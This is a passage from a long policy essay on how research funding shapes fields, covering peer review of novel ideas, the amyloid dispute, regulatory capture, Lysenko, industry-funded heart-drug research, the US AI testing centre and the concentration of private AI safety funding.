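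Neither analysis could measure the results of proposals that the NIH rejected, such as Dennis Slamon's, which led to Herceptin after the Army funded it. Citations are also a poor check on shared prejudice. If a whole field dislikes an idea, reviewers will score it low and researchers won't cite it, so the low scores and low citation counts will appear to confirm each other.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues describe an experiment on how reviewers judge novel proposals. At an American medical school, 142 researchers each scored 15 of 150 short proposals, assigned at random and with the applicants' names hidden. A proposal counted as novel if it combined topics that rarely or never appeared together in earlier papers. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.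 The second result is the opposite of what Alvin Weinberg, who warned that specialists share the same enthusiasms, would have predicted.

Random assignment makes this the least confounded of the three studies, but it shows only that reviewers gave novel ideas lower scores. Most highly novel ideas may deserve low scores. To find out, a funder would have to pay for some proposals that reviewers disliked and track the results.

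### After a leader's death

Scientists can also discourage new ideas without acting as reviewers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active. They mapped small subfields of work closely related to each scientist's papers and compared them with the subfields of similar scientists who had not died.

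After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published much less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different literature, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Few of the stars had been editing journals or sitting on NIH panels when they died, so they can't have kept many rivals out by personally blocking their papers or grants. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leader in the leader's own subfield. They were also slower to enter subfields where the star's collaborators formed a close group or controlled funding and journals.

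An 8% rise is noticeable, but it hardly suggests that dozens of rivals had been waiting to enter every subfield. The stars had often built the subfields, and the newcomers may have left useful work elsewhere, so the rise doesn't show that science would go faster without its leaders. The study does count against Polanyi's claim that scientists exercise authority over each other without anyone standing above the rest.

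### The dispute over amyloid

Alzheimer's research is the most famous case in which a self-governing field may have narrowed too far. Under the *amyloid hypothesis*, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, the disease starts when beta-amyloid, a protein fragment, builds up in the brain. Tangles of another protein, tau, then form, brain cells die, and dementia follows. Strong genetic evidence supported the hypothesis. Some families develop Alzheimer's unusually early because they inherit mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and most have amyloid deposits in the brain by middle age.

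Scientists who preferred other explanations of Alzheimer's disease, such as infection or inflammation, say their careers suffered for it. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen of them for the medical news site STAT. They told her that believers in amyloid had influenced which papers leading journals published and who got grants and tenure. Meanwhile, many drugs aimed at amyloid failed in large trials. In 2022 the magazine *Science* reported signs of doctored images in a 2006 paper about one form of amyloid, which the journal retracted two years later. The genetic evidence for the amyloid hypothesis did not depend on that paper, so the scandal damaged the hypothesis less than some headlines suggested.

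Then two drugs worked, at least a little. Lecanemab is an antibody that clears amyloid from the brain. In 2022, Christopher van Dyck and colleagues reported a trial in which 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's took either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Those on the drug got worse by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale and those on the placebo by 1.66, so the drug slowed decline by 27%. The next year, John Sims and colleagues reported that a similar drug, donanemab, slowed decline by 22% on their main scale, and by 35% in people with less tau in their brains.

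Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis can fairly say that reviewers who backed it through twenty years of failure were right that removing amyloid would help. But many doctors doubt that patients or their families would notice a difference of 0.45 points. Brain swelling also showed up on scans in about one in eight people on lecanemab and a quarter of those on donanemab.

The trials therefore show that amyloid contributes to the disease, but not how much it contributes or whether the field needed to focus on it so heavily. By Kitcher's reasoning, the field would have benefited if a sizeable minority of researchers had worked on something else, even if amyloid was the most promising target in 1995. Nobody can say how large that minority should have been, and other approaches have also had failures. In November 2025 the drug company Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, which some researchers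 hoped would reduce inflammation in the brain, had not slowed Alzheimer's in two large trials.

The field is broader now, with 138 drugs aimed at 15 disease processes in trials in 2025, according to a count by Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues. The money Congress added from 2016 probably helped, because a larger budget lets a panel fund an unpopular idea without refusing a popular one. If so, the increase made it easier for scientists to disagree, even though it looked wasteful when measured against disease burden.

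### The White House plan of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 the White House published a plan that relies on several of these findings. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, argues in *Science* (Kratsios, 2026) that review panels tend to fund the least divisive ideas instead of the most promising ones, and that agencies face no consequences for rejecting a breakthrough. He wants the government to give more support to individual scientists and less to established institutions.

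In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, a memorandum to government agencies, Kratsios and Vought (2026) tell agencies to offer more grants of five years or longer, with all the money committed in the first year. They also want small "fast grants" that take under a month to decide. They suggest letting working scientists hand out some of the money and testing "golden tickets", which let one reviewer recommend a proposal that the panel might reject. The memorandum is less critical of peer review than the White House's publicity was. It says agencies should "supplement" consensus review, which it praises for advancing established lines of research. Agencies with research budgets of $3 billion or more had 90 days to submit plans.

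The administration is also moving money towards AI. Its Genesis Mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The memorandum also puts the physical sciences ahead of the life sciences (McKenzie, 2026, *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*), so biomedical researchers, whose records supply most of the evidence, could lose money.

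That evidence supports parts of the plan. Boudreau's experiment and the finding that panels can barely rank strong proposals are both reasons to try golden tickets, which the National Science Foundation is already piloting. The NIH would find it harder to use them because the law requires a majority of peer reviewers to approve its grants, as rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding* points out.

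The case for long grants is weaker than Kratsios makes it sound. He writes that Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at nearly double the rate of similarly accomplished scientists, but does not mention that the institute had chosen them for their promise. He also cites the study of star scientists who died, but its finding supports a different policy from the Hughes result. Giving ten-year budgets to the most eminent people in each subfield may strengthen the leaders whom outsiders are reluctant to challenge. The plan's support for early-career researchers would reduce that risk if they get a good share of the money.

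Myers found that moving scientists to a distant topic is expensive. Adding a fashionable word to a proposal is easy, though, as the increase in Alzheimer's funding showed, so the shift towards AI may lead researchers to include AI in proposals that don't need it. Kratsios and Vought seem to have anticipated this, since they tell agencies to avoid projects that use AI without a clear reason. Enforcing that will require reviewers who understand both AI and the science.

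The best idea in the plan may be Kratsios's proposal that each science agency have a unit that experiments with ways of funding research. Such a unit could, for instance, randomly choose which NIH panels get golden tickets, then compare the projects funded by panels with and without them. Most existing evidence on these methods comes from comparing people who were already different, so experiments like this would provide much better evidence.

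Rules that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026 could matter more than all of this. They would give political appointees the final say on research grants, according to Vergano's *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (2026). Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported almost half a million responses. Congress then blocked the rules, but only until 11 December, according to *Oppose OMB's Political Attacks on Scientific Research* (2026), by the campaign group 5 Calls. Kratsios defended the change before a congressional committee, saying that fewer grants now aimed at groundbreaking ideas.

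None of the biomedical studies supports that defence. They show that expert reviewers are cautious and imprecise, but offer no evidence that a political appointee would spot breakthroughs more often. Li and Agha's results suggest that an appointee who overruled reviewers would lose useful information. Hegde and Sampat found lobbying fairly harmless in a system where politicians could urge funding decisions but not make them, and the rule would remove that protection. It would also make capture easier, because anyone who wanted a grant programme to serve their own interests would have fewer people to persuade.

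### What could carry over to AI safety research

The persistence of NIH budgets is probably the finding that applies best to AI safety. People build careers and laboratories around whatever a funder supports first, and then have good reasons to defend it. AI safety research is young, so funders are making those first choices now, and they should not expect the field to correct a bad one by itself within a few years. AI safety also has no measure like the DALY. Researchers could show that lung disease gets little money relative to the harm it causes because they had measured that harm. Nobody can do the same for a catastrophe that has not happened, so neglect will be harder to prove in AI safety.

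Myers's work suggests recruiting students who have not yet chosen a topic and people whose skills are already close to what AI safety needs, such as computer security specialists who could protect model weights. It also suggests watching for existing work relabelled as safety research. Work that makes a model more useful often makes it somewhat more reliable too, so applicants can honestly describe much ordinary AI development as safety research. A funder who wants something other than ordinary development has to read the proposals closely or ask what the applicant would do without the grant.

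Funding people instead of projects has an extra advantage in a field where companies replace their models within months. A three-year project that looked sensible when the researcher applied may be pointless by its second year, and someone with a Hughes-style appointment can drop it. But a funder with an urgent problem cannot count on any of these people to work on it.

Boudreau's experiment would be cheap to repeat. A donor could take a hundred AI safety proposals, assign them at random to reviewers inside and outside the field, and see whether novel proposals received lower scores. Funding a few that the reviewers disliked would be even more useful.

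The amyloid dispute is the most worrying comparison for AI safety. Alzheimer's researchers disagreed for decades, but they could give patients a drug and measure whether they declined more slowly, and both sides eventually conceded some points because of the results. If alignment researchers settle too early on one explanation of how very capable systems go wrong, they may have no comparable trials to show that it is mistaken.

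## What capture is and how to recognise it

The worry about giving political appointees the final say on research grants is that it will lead to *capture*, where a body meant to serve the public starts to favour the interests of a party that has power over it. Critics of central direction often predict this outcome. Their prediction is hard to check because almost every public decision benefits somebody, and the losers can always suspect the winners of having arranged it.

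### From Stigler's theory to a test

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler treated the state's power to compel people as a resource that industries try to use. He thought that regulation was, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it, established firms often prefer rules that keep newcomers out. When he wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Some critics now suspect that AI companies asking for regulation have the same motive.

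Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people have linked the two ever since. Scientists can be an interest group too. Stigler counted universities among the groups that live off the state. He noted that the leading ones had never found a way to exclude other claimants for federal research money, so he expected their share to shrink.

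His evidence included lorry weight limits from the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to lorries. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. That difference is hard to explain as a way to protect the roads. But across all the states, limits were also looser where the roads were better, as we would expect if governments were worried about road damage, so only part of the pattern suggests the railways' influence.

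Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that Stigler and his followers were too quick to infer a policy's purpose from its beneficiaries. Any regulation moves money around, so a search for winners will always find some. They require three things from anyone who claims that capture has occurred:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be shown wrong;
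- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special interest;
- intent and action by the party that gains, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator does not prove that it did so. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because as it aged it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted this letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected them to. Even the case of the airline board, which they consider the closest to proven, does not fully meet the third requirement.

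They accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are more common. That is a sensible rule for historians, but someone designing a research body has to guard against capture before it happens, and can reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

The first requirement is the most awkward because people disagree about what the public interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the laws Congress has passed, then asking whether an industry has pulled policy away from the aims of those laws. For a research body, the equivalent is the purpose it was set up to serve.

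Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the captured body than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish or replace it. So solid proof that a company had influenced a research funder would not by itself be a reason to close the funder down. They also describe *corrosive capture*, in which an industry gets rules weakened instead of getting rules that shut out rivals. This is the more likely danger for a body that tests products, because a company would usually like the body to run fewer tests or keep quiet about the results.

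### Mistakes, elections and shared outlooks

A public body can make a terrible decision without being captured. The simplest explanation for the European Commission's choice of the Human Brain Project, for instance, is that it believed unrealistic promises.

Elected governments are also entitled to change what research is for. When the US Congress greatly increased spending on dementia, it did so openly, and voters could remove the people responsible. Carpenter and Moss think that changes made through elected bodies are less likely to count as capture than changes an agency makes by itself, but they don't rule it out, because industries can capture legislatures too. A democratic mandate gives a government more authority to set the aims of research than to judge its results.

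Capture is harder to distinguish from a shared outlook. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak asks why American bank regulators so often sided with banks before the crash of 2007-2008, although few were taking bribes. He suggests that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially, and he calls this *cultural capture*.

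Experiments make these influences plausible. Swiss army trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money in a bargaining game to players labelled "stars", although the experimenters had in effect assigned the label by chance. Kwak also tells of a bank executive who, in 2010, mistook an employee of one of the banks' older regulators for someone from the new consumer protection bureau. The employee corrected him, saying "No, I'm one of you."

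Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to cultural capture as to other kinds. A change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately caused it for their own benefit. Kwak admits that this will usually be impossible to prove. In a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he wrote that he "completely" conceded the problem of identifying cultural capture, since every regulatory decision has several possible causes.

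Research bodies are especially exposed to this kind of influence because the people competent to judge a field have usually trained with the people they are judging. A government that tests AI models needs staff skilled enough to work for the companies that make them, and many of those staff will have friends there. These ties are a good reason to hire some people from elsewhere, but they do not show that the companies have captured the testers.

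### The objection to central direction

The argument that central direction invites capture has four premises:

1. Central direction concentrates power over research.
2. Concentrated power is worth seizing, so people with something to gain will try to seize it.
3. Those who succeed will bend research towards their own interests.
4. A centrally directed field has fewer ways to correct this than a field with many independent funders and laboratories.

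The first premise is nearly true by definition when one body decides everything, but much less so when several ministries and agencies have separate budgets. The second depends on what the body controls. A company that captures it can win contracts if the body sets a programme's aims, and can declare its own product safe if the body judges the results.

The third premise has exceptions. For example, patients' groups lobbied for rare diseases and gained from it, but their lobbying did not seem to shift medical research priorities away from the public interest.

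The fourth premise matters most, because capture does limited damage in a field that soon corrects it. The premise is also comparative, so critics of central direction have to show both that directed fields correct themselves badly and that dispersed fields do better.

### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

The Soviet state built one of the world's leading schools of genetics and later destroyed it. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, the plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov was running 400 research stations with about 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. Vavilov collected seeds from about fifty countries, hoping to breed crops that would end hunger.

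Trofim Lysenko was a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how he made his name with vernalisation, chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. He claimed that it would greatly increase yields and that the plants would pass the change on to their offspring. In November 1929 several leading plant scientists called the technique promising but advised thorough tests before wide use. The authorities ignored this advice and ordered its immediate use in 1931.

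Soviet leaders were desperate for quick results, because Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms and agriculture was collapsing. About six million people died in the famine of 1932-1933. Geneticists offered new crop varieties in four or five years, while Lysenko offered them in two or three. The agriculture minister told Vavilov to give Lysenko every assistance, and Vavilov did so in good faith.

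By 1935 it was clear that vernalisation took too much labour to be practical and could even do harm, since fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed the failure on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. With the ideologist Isai Prezent, he developed a doctrine that denied the existence of genes and held that plants could be "retrained". They named it after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who had recently died and whose main ideas were unrelated to theirs.

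Vavilov lost the presidency of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1935. In April 1937 Lysenko complained that the academy's leaders were giving his work too little support, and soon afterwards the state shot the academy's new president and two other senior members. The state executed 12 of the academy's 52 members on false charges between 1936 and 1938. Lysenko became president in 1938. In 1939 he and Prezent sent the prime minister, Viacheslav Molotov, a complaint about Vavilov, which led to Vavilov's arrest in 1940. Vavilov starved to death in prison in early 1943, and Lysenko took over his Institute of Genetics.

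Even then, universities still taught genetics, and after the war biologists attacked Lysenko's ideas at conferences and in letters to the Communist Party. In October 1947 he appealed to Stalin for measures against the geneticists. Another famine had just killed about two million people, and Lysenko was promising a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual harvest. Stalin replied four days later that Michurin's approach to biology was the only scientific one.

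Stalin personally reviewed the speech Lysenko gave at the academy's session in Moscow, which ran from 31 July to 7 August 1948 and drew about 700 people. The speech took up the whole first day. Lysenko divided biology into two political camps, calling belief in a substance of heredity reactionary and belief in the inheritance of acquired traits correct. Until the party newspaper, Pravda, printed the speech on 4 August, some of those present still thought the party would not settle a scientific question. On the last day Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved the speech, and three of his critics recanted.

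The session ended the teaching of genetics and open research in the subject. Officials withdrew textbooks, dismissed teachers and researchers across the country, and had laboratories destroy their stocks of fruit flies. The evolutionary biologist Ivan Schmalhausen, one of Lysenko's main targets, lost his university chair and the institute he directed. The Academy of Sciences closed Nikolai Dubinin's genetics laboratory, and he spent the next few years studying birds.

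Genetics remained suppressed after Stalin died in 1953, because his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also came to support Lysenko. In 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko. He lost the presidency of the agricultural academy the next year, but regained it in 1961. Some geneticists meanwhile took refuge in physics institutes, which Lysenko did not control. Genetics returned to education only after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964. Inspectors then examined Lysenko's experimental farm and found that he had misrepresented its results. The evidence against Lysenko's methods had been available for thirty years, but everyone with the power to act on it answered to a leader who had already sided with him.

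This case meets the test for capture better than the airline board does. The public interest was more food, which the Soviet government said it wanted. Policy shifted from tested breeding methods to untested ones, and Lysenko's complaints and letters show that he worked for that shift. He was using Stalin to defeat his rivals, even though Stalin was also using him to bring science under the party's control, so this was not simply a case of Stalin directing science. Nobody can defend the shift as democratically mandated, since Soviet voters had no real choice.

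Lysenko's rise shows that all four premises can hold at once, and how much harm can follow, but it is little guide to how often they hold. The police removed many of his opponents, whereas a geneticist who lost an argument with a minister in a democracy could usually move to another employer. Soviet physics and mathematics also flourished under the same centralised government. Physicists had an advantage because Stalin badly wanted an atomic bomb and could tell whether it worked, whereas Lysenko could blame a bad harvest on saboteurs.

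The disaster for biology came from letting the government decide which theory of heredity was true, not from its asking for more grain.

### Honest researchers and a biased field

Fields with many funders can go badly wrong too. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017), a paper by two philosophers, argues that a company can bias a whole field without corrupting any researchers. It only has to find people whose honest methods already suit its interests and fund more of their work.

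Their example is a group of heart drugs. In the 1970s doctors knew that an irregular heartbeat came before most heart attacks, and many hoped that suppressing it with drugs would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might sometimes make the heartbeat worse. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients survived. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged it by whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years.

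Drug companies funded the researchers who used the faster method. When the companies organised a conference on how regulators should judge the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it, and one speaker said measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". The companies later cancelled Winkle's contracts after he identified a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous studies. Morganroth had held the same views since before he worked with industry. But researchers who kept such views had funding, so they published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their method became standard, even among scientists no company paid.

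Then a large trial compared the drugs with a placebo, and researchers reported in 1989 that the drugs made patients more likely to die. In the full results, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Researchers stopped a second trial early because a third drug, moricizine, caused too many heart deaths in the first two weeks, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

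To show that this could happen without any dishonesty, they adapted Zollman's model of researchers who choose between two treatments. In their version, 20 researchers compare giving no drug, which truly succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher has a slightly different way of measuring success, so some see the drug as better than it is. A company funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success by more than a set margin, and the money lets them run more trials. From time to time a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies somebody's method. The chance of copying a particular researcher is

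number of trials that researcher runs ÷ number of trials everyone runs

Suppose ten researchers each run 75 trials a round, and one of them uses a method that makes the drug look better than it is. A newcomer has a 10% chance of copying that researcher. If a company pays for that researcher to run another 100 trials, the chance rises to 175 ÷ 850, or about 21%. Over many rounds, the method spreads. In the simulations, even modest funding made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced the likelihood further.

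Holman and Bruner then added a public funder with no interest in the drug. When it rewarded the most productive researchers, it made the bias worse. For example, if it supports anyone who runs at least 75 trials, a researcher who can run 60 alone and 20 more with company money will qualify, but a colleague who runs 70 without company money will not. The public funder helped only when it ignored company-funded trials.

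The company had no effect when everyone measured success in the same way, because it had no methods to choose between. This qualifies the argument for variety in research. Having scientists try different treatments is useful if they agree on how to tell which one works, but if they disagree about that too, a company can pick the measure it likes. AI safety researchers have many tests and little agreement about what the tests show, so companies that choose which outside researchers to support could have this effect without intending it.

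Despite the scale of the disaster, the heart drug case might not count as capture, again because of intent. The drug companies acted, and research moved away from what patients needed, which was to stay alive. But Carpenter and Moss require an industry to push knowingly against the public interest, and the companies may well have believed that the drugs saved lives.

The model shows only that industrial selection is possible, and a single drug disaster cannot show how common it is. Still, the case is a serious problem for the view that dispersing power is enough to prevent capture. Its correction supports part of the fourth premise, because it took about ten years from Lown's warning instead of thirty, and nobody went to prison for asking the question. But the correction came about because the National Institutes of Health paid for a trial that companies had considered too expensive, not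 because scientists spontaneously adjusted to each other's results. Some of the researchers whom industry had funded helped to run the trial. The field needed a public authority rich enough to pay for a decisive test and independent enough to publish the result.

### The American AI testing centre

A small body in the US Commerce Department is meant to provide tests of this kind for AI. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses the safety of new AI systems. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

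CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

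Critics fear that officials could soften or bury CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. The centre's task provides a reasonable benchmark for the public interest, since a safety assessment is of little use to people who never see it. There has also been a shift, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports. But the loss of two directors in a few months, or a decision to keep security findings secret, could explain that without any outside pressure. Publication had stopped by August, and the request to report to the White House seems to have come later, so it may not have been the cause.

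The case for capture is weakest on the third requirement. Nothing in the report shows a company asking CAISSI to stop publishing, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The suspected captor could instead be the White House, but a president is normally entitled to supervise a government department. Supervision would become capture if officials changed or withheld a safety finding to benefit themselves or a company, and no evidence of that has come out.

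Capture is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. The next step would be to compare CAISSI's internal assessments with what it told the public and the companies, and to find out who decided to stop publishing. Meanwhile, CAISSI's protections have weakened. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) found that the Commerce Department had removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The story concerned the Census Bureau, but CAISSI belongs to the same department.

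Some people think that being closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because direct access to President Roosevelt helped Vannevar Bush's wartime research office get money and cooperation, and a testing body with $10 million and no permanent director is easy to ignore. But Roosevelt wanted to know when a weapon did not work. A White House that wants American AI companies to stay ahead of their rivals may be less eager to hear that an American model is unsafe, and access would then give CAISSI influence only when its findings were favourable.

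### Safeguards

Having several funders weakens the first premise, because nobody can seize a whole field by taking over one of them. It also weakens the fourth, because researchers rejected by one funder can try another. But the heart drug model shows that if every funder rewards the same publication record, each will add to a bias that a company has introduced. At least one funder should judge applicants in its own way, and it should probably give less weight to work paid for by a company with a stake in the result.

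A fixed term for a director makes the third premise less likely to hold. If the director of a testing body serves for five years and can be dismissed only for misconduct, the director can report an unwelcome result and keep the job. CAISSI's director in April had no such protection. The same rule would protect a director who was already serving an outside interest, so the appointment should need the consent of more than one politician and the term should not be renewable. A fixed term does little to prevent cultural capture, particularly if the director hopes to work for one of the companies afterwards.

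A duty to publish helps with the second and fourth premises. A company has less to gain from influencing a tester that must publish every assessment by a set date, and outsiders can see when the results look odd. The duty needs an exception for details that would help attackers, and anyone who wanted to hide a result would try to use that exception. A committee of legislators with security clearance could review whatever the tester withheld. Publication is also of little use if people can't respond freely, as Soviet geneticists couldn't after Pravda printed Lysenko's speech.

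The most direct way to make a body less worth capturing is to limit what it decides. A government agency could choose which dangers to test for and pay for the tests, while independent laboratories ran them and published their own conclusions. Anyone who captured the agency could still steer money away from inconvenient tests, but would find it much harder to change the laboratories' conclusions.

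## How companies and large donors steer AI safety research

Fixed terms and duties to publish can help protect a public body from capture, but much of the power over AI safety research lies outside public bodies. Companies and a large donor set many of the field's priorities. Nobody appointed them to do this, and they gained their influence because they had the money, the models and the jobs.

### Who pays

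Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives more to AI safety than any other donor. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. The estimates below for the largest private funders date from mid-2026 and are based mostly on public announcements.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
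|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

Smaller funds gave roughly another $19 million in 2025, so Coefficient Giving's share of the total was a little over 70%. If the forecasts are right, its share will fall to about 56% in 2026, even though its giving will more than double.

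Several of these figures are uncertain. The $400 million is the sum of published grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which is for catastrophic risks in general, and it excludes unpublished grants. Longview's forecast is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and the $250 million is a guess at how much of that will go to AI safety. Some money is counted twice because Coefficient Giving supports some of the smaller funders. Much of the total pays for policy work and training instead of research.

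Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published soon after the donor changed its name, gives a much lower figure of just over $205 million since January 2024. At about $100 million a year, the donor's share of 2025 giving would be nearer 40%. The second fund probably explains part of the difference. Coefficient Giving is the largest donor by either figure, but it dominates only if the higher one is right.

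Governments have also become large funders. One 2026 history of the field, built from 323 documented events, attributes about $159 million to Britain's AI Security Institute, including its Alignment Project for outside researchers, and $74 million to ARIA. Its compiler concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But the history has no annual totals for Coefficient Giving after 2024. If the donor gave close to $400 million in 2025, that alone would exceed the $335 million in grants that the history lists from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026. So even if government money did overtake philanthropy around 2023, it may not have been ahead in 2025.

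None of these counts includes what companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be more than all the donors give.

### Whether two large donors would be better than one

Coefficient Giving wants other donors to join it. It says it can usually point them to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones its main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, fund. If so, there are good projects the couple don't fund, perhaps because they would rather not or because the staff are short of time.

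In 2026 an adviser to large donors argued that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. People who have grown rich from AI may soon give away tens of billions of dollars, and the adviser wanted some of it to go to new or smaller grantmakers. The adviser also runs a small fund, and both advisers and small funds would gain from this, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

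A donor's power over an organisation depends on how much the organisation relies on its money. Even in a field with a dozen donors, if only one is large enough to keep a typical research group going, a single programme officer's doubts can close that group. The donor also steers the field without giving orders, because people try to guess what it wants. An adviser recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan.

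A major donor can also fail suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, announced about $160 million when it launched in 2022. It had paid out $18.7 million in named AI safety grants by the time the exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to give money back. FTX provided a fairly small share of the field's funding, and losing Coefficient Giving would be far worse.

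The main objection is that more donors means more chances to fund something harmful. If several donors can act alone, a dangerous project needs approval from only the most optimistic one, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose each donor approves 60% of good projects and mistakes 10% of harmful ones for good. Given 100 good proposals and 10 harmful ones, one donor would fund an average of 60 good projects and 1 harmful one. Two donors who judge independently would both refuse a good project with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they would fund 84 good projects on average, along with 1.9 harmful ones.

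The second donor therefore adds 24 good projects and 0.9 harmful ones. The benefit outweighs the harm unless a harmful project does at least 27 times as much damage as a good one does good. Such a project would be hard to imagine in most charitable work, but it is less far-fetched in AI safety, where a grant could speed up the development of dangerous abilities or help to publish a method of attack.

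The adviser replies that a handful of donors can compare their assessments. This would reduce the curse, but donors who talk a lot may also come to agree on what is promising, and two donors who always agree would fund the same 60 projects as one. They would do better to warn each other about dangers without saying which projects they like.

The example also assumes enough money for every approved project, which fits the adviser's prediction that donations will exceed the capacity to spend them. The adviser doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, but Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are forecast to increase two and a half times. Either the forecast is too high or staff time limits Coefficient Giving less than the adviser thinks.

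A new donor might not be independent. It would probably hire from Coefficient Giving or the same community. The potential donors rich enough to match Tuna and Moskovitz are mostly Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on the value of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Although their money would make the field less dependent on one donor, it would also tie the field more closely to the AI industry.

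An easier alternative to a second donor is for Coefficient Giving to give part of its budget to outsiders who make grants on their own judgement, as the small platform Manifund does. These outsiders would still depend on Coefficient Giving to renew their budgets, so a separate donor is better. But the benefit comes from independent judgement as well as separate money. A second donor with the same staff and sympathies as Coefficient Giving would mostly protect the field if a major funder collapsed, as FTX did.

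### What outsiders cannot study

Outside researchers need information that more money would not get them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds that AI companies have and independent researchers generally lack: records of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests.

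Without these, some questions are nearly impossible to answer. An outsider can test whether a chatbot flatters people in a laboratory conversation, but not how its flattery affects millions of users over a year. Businesses that build products on a company's model are often responsible for adding their own safeguards, and Strauss and colleagues found almost no published research on how many do so. Outsiders mostly have to rely on old chat logs and press reports of incidents.

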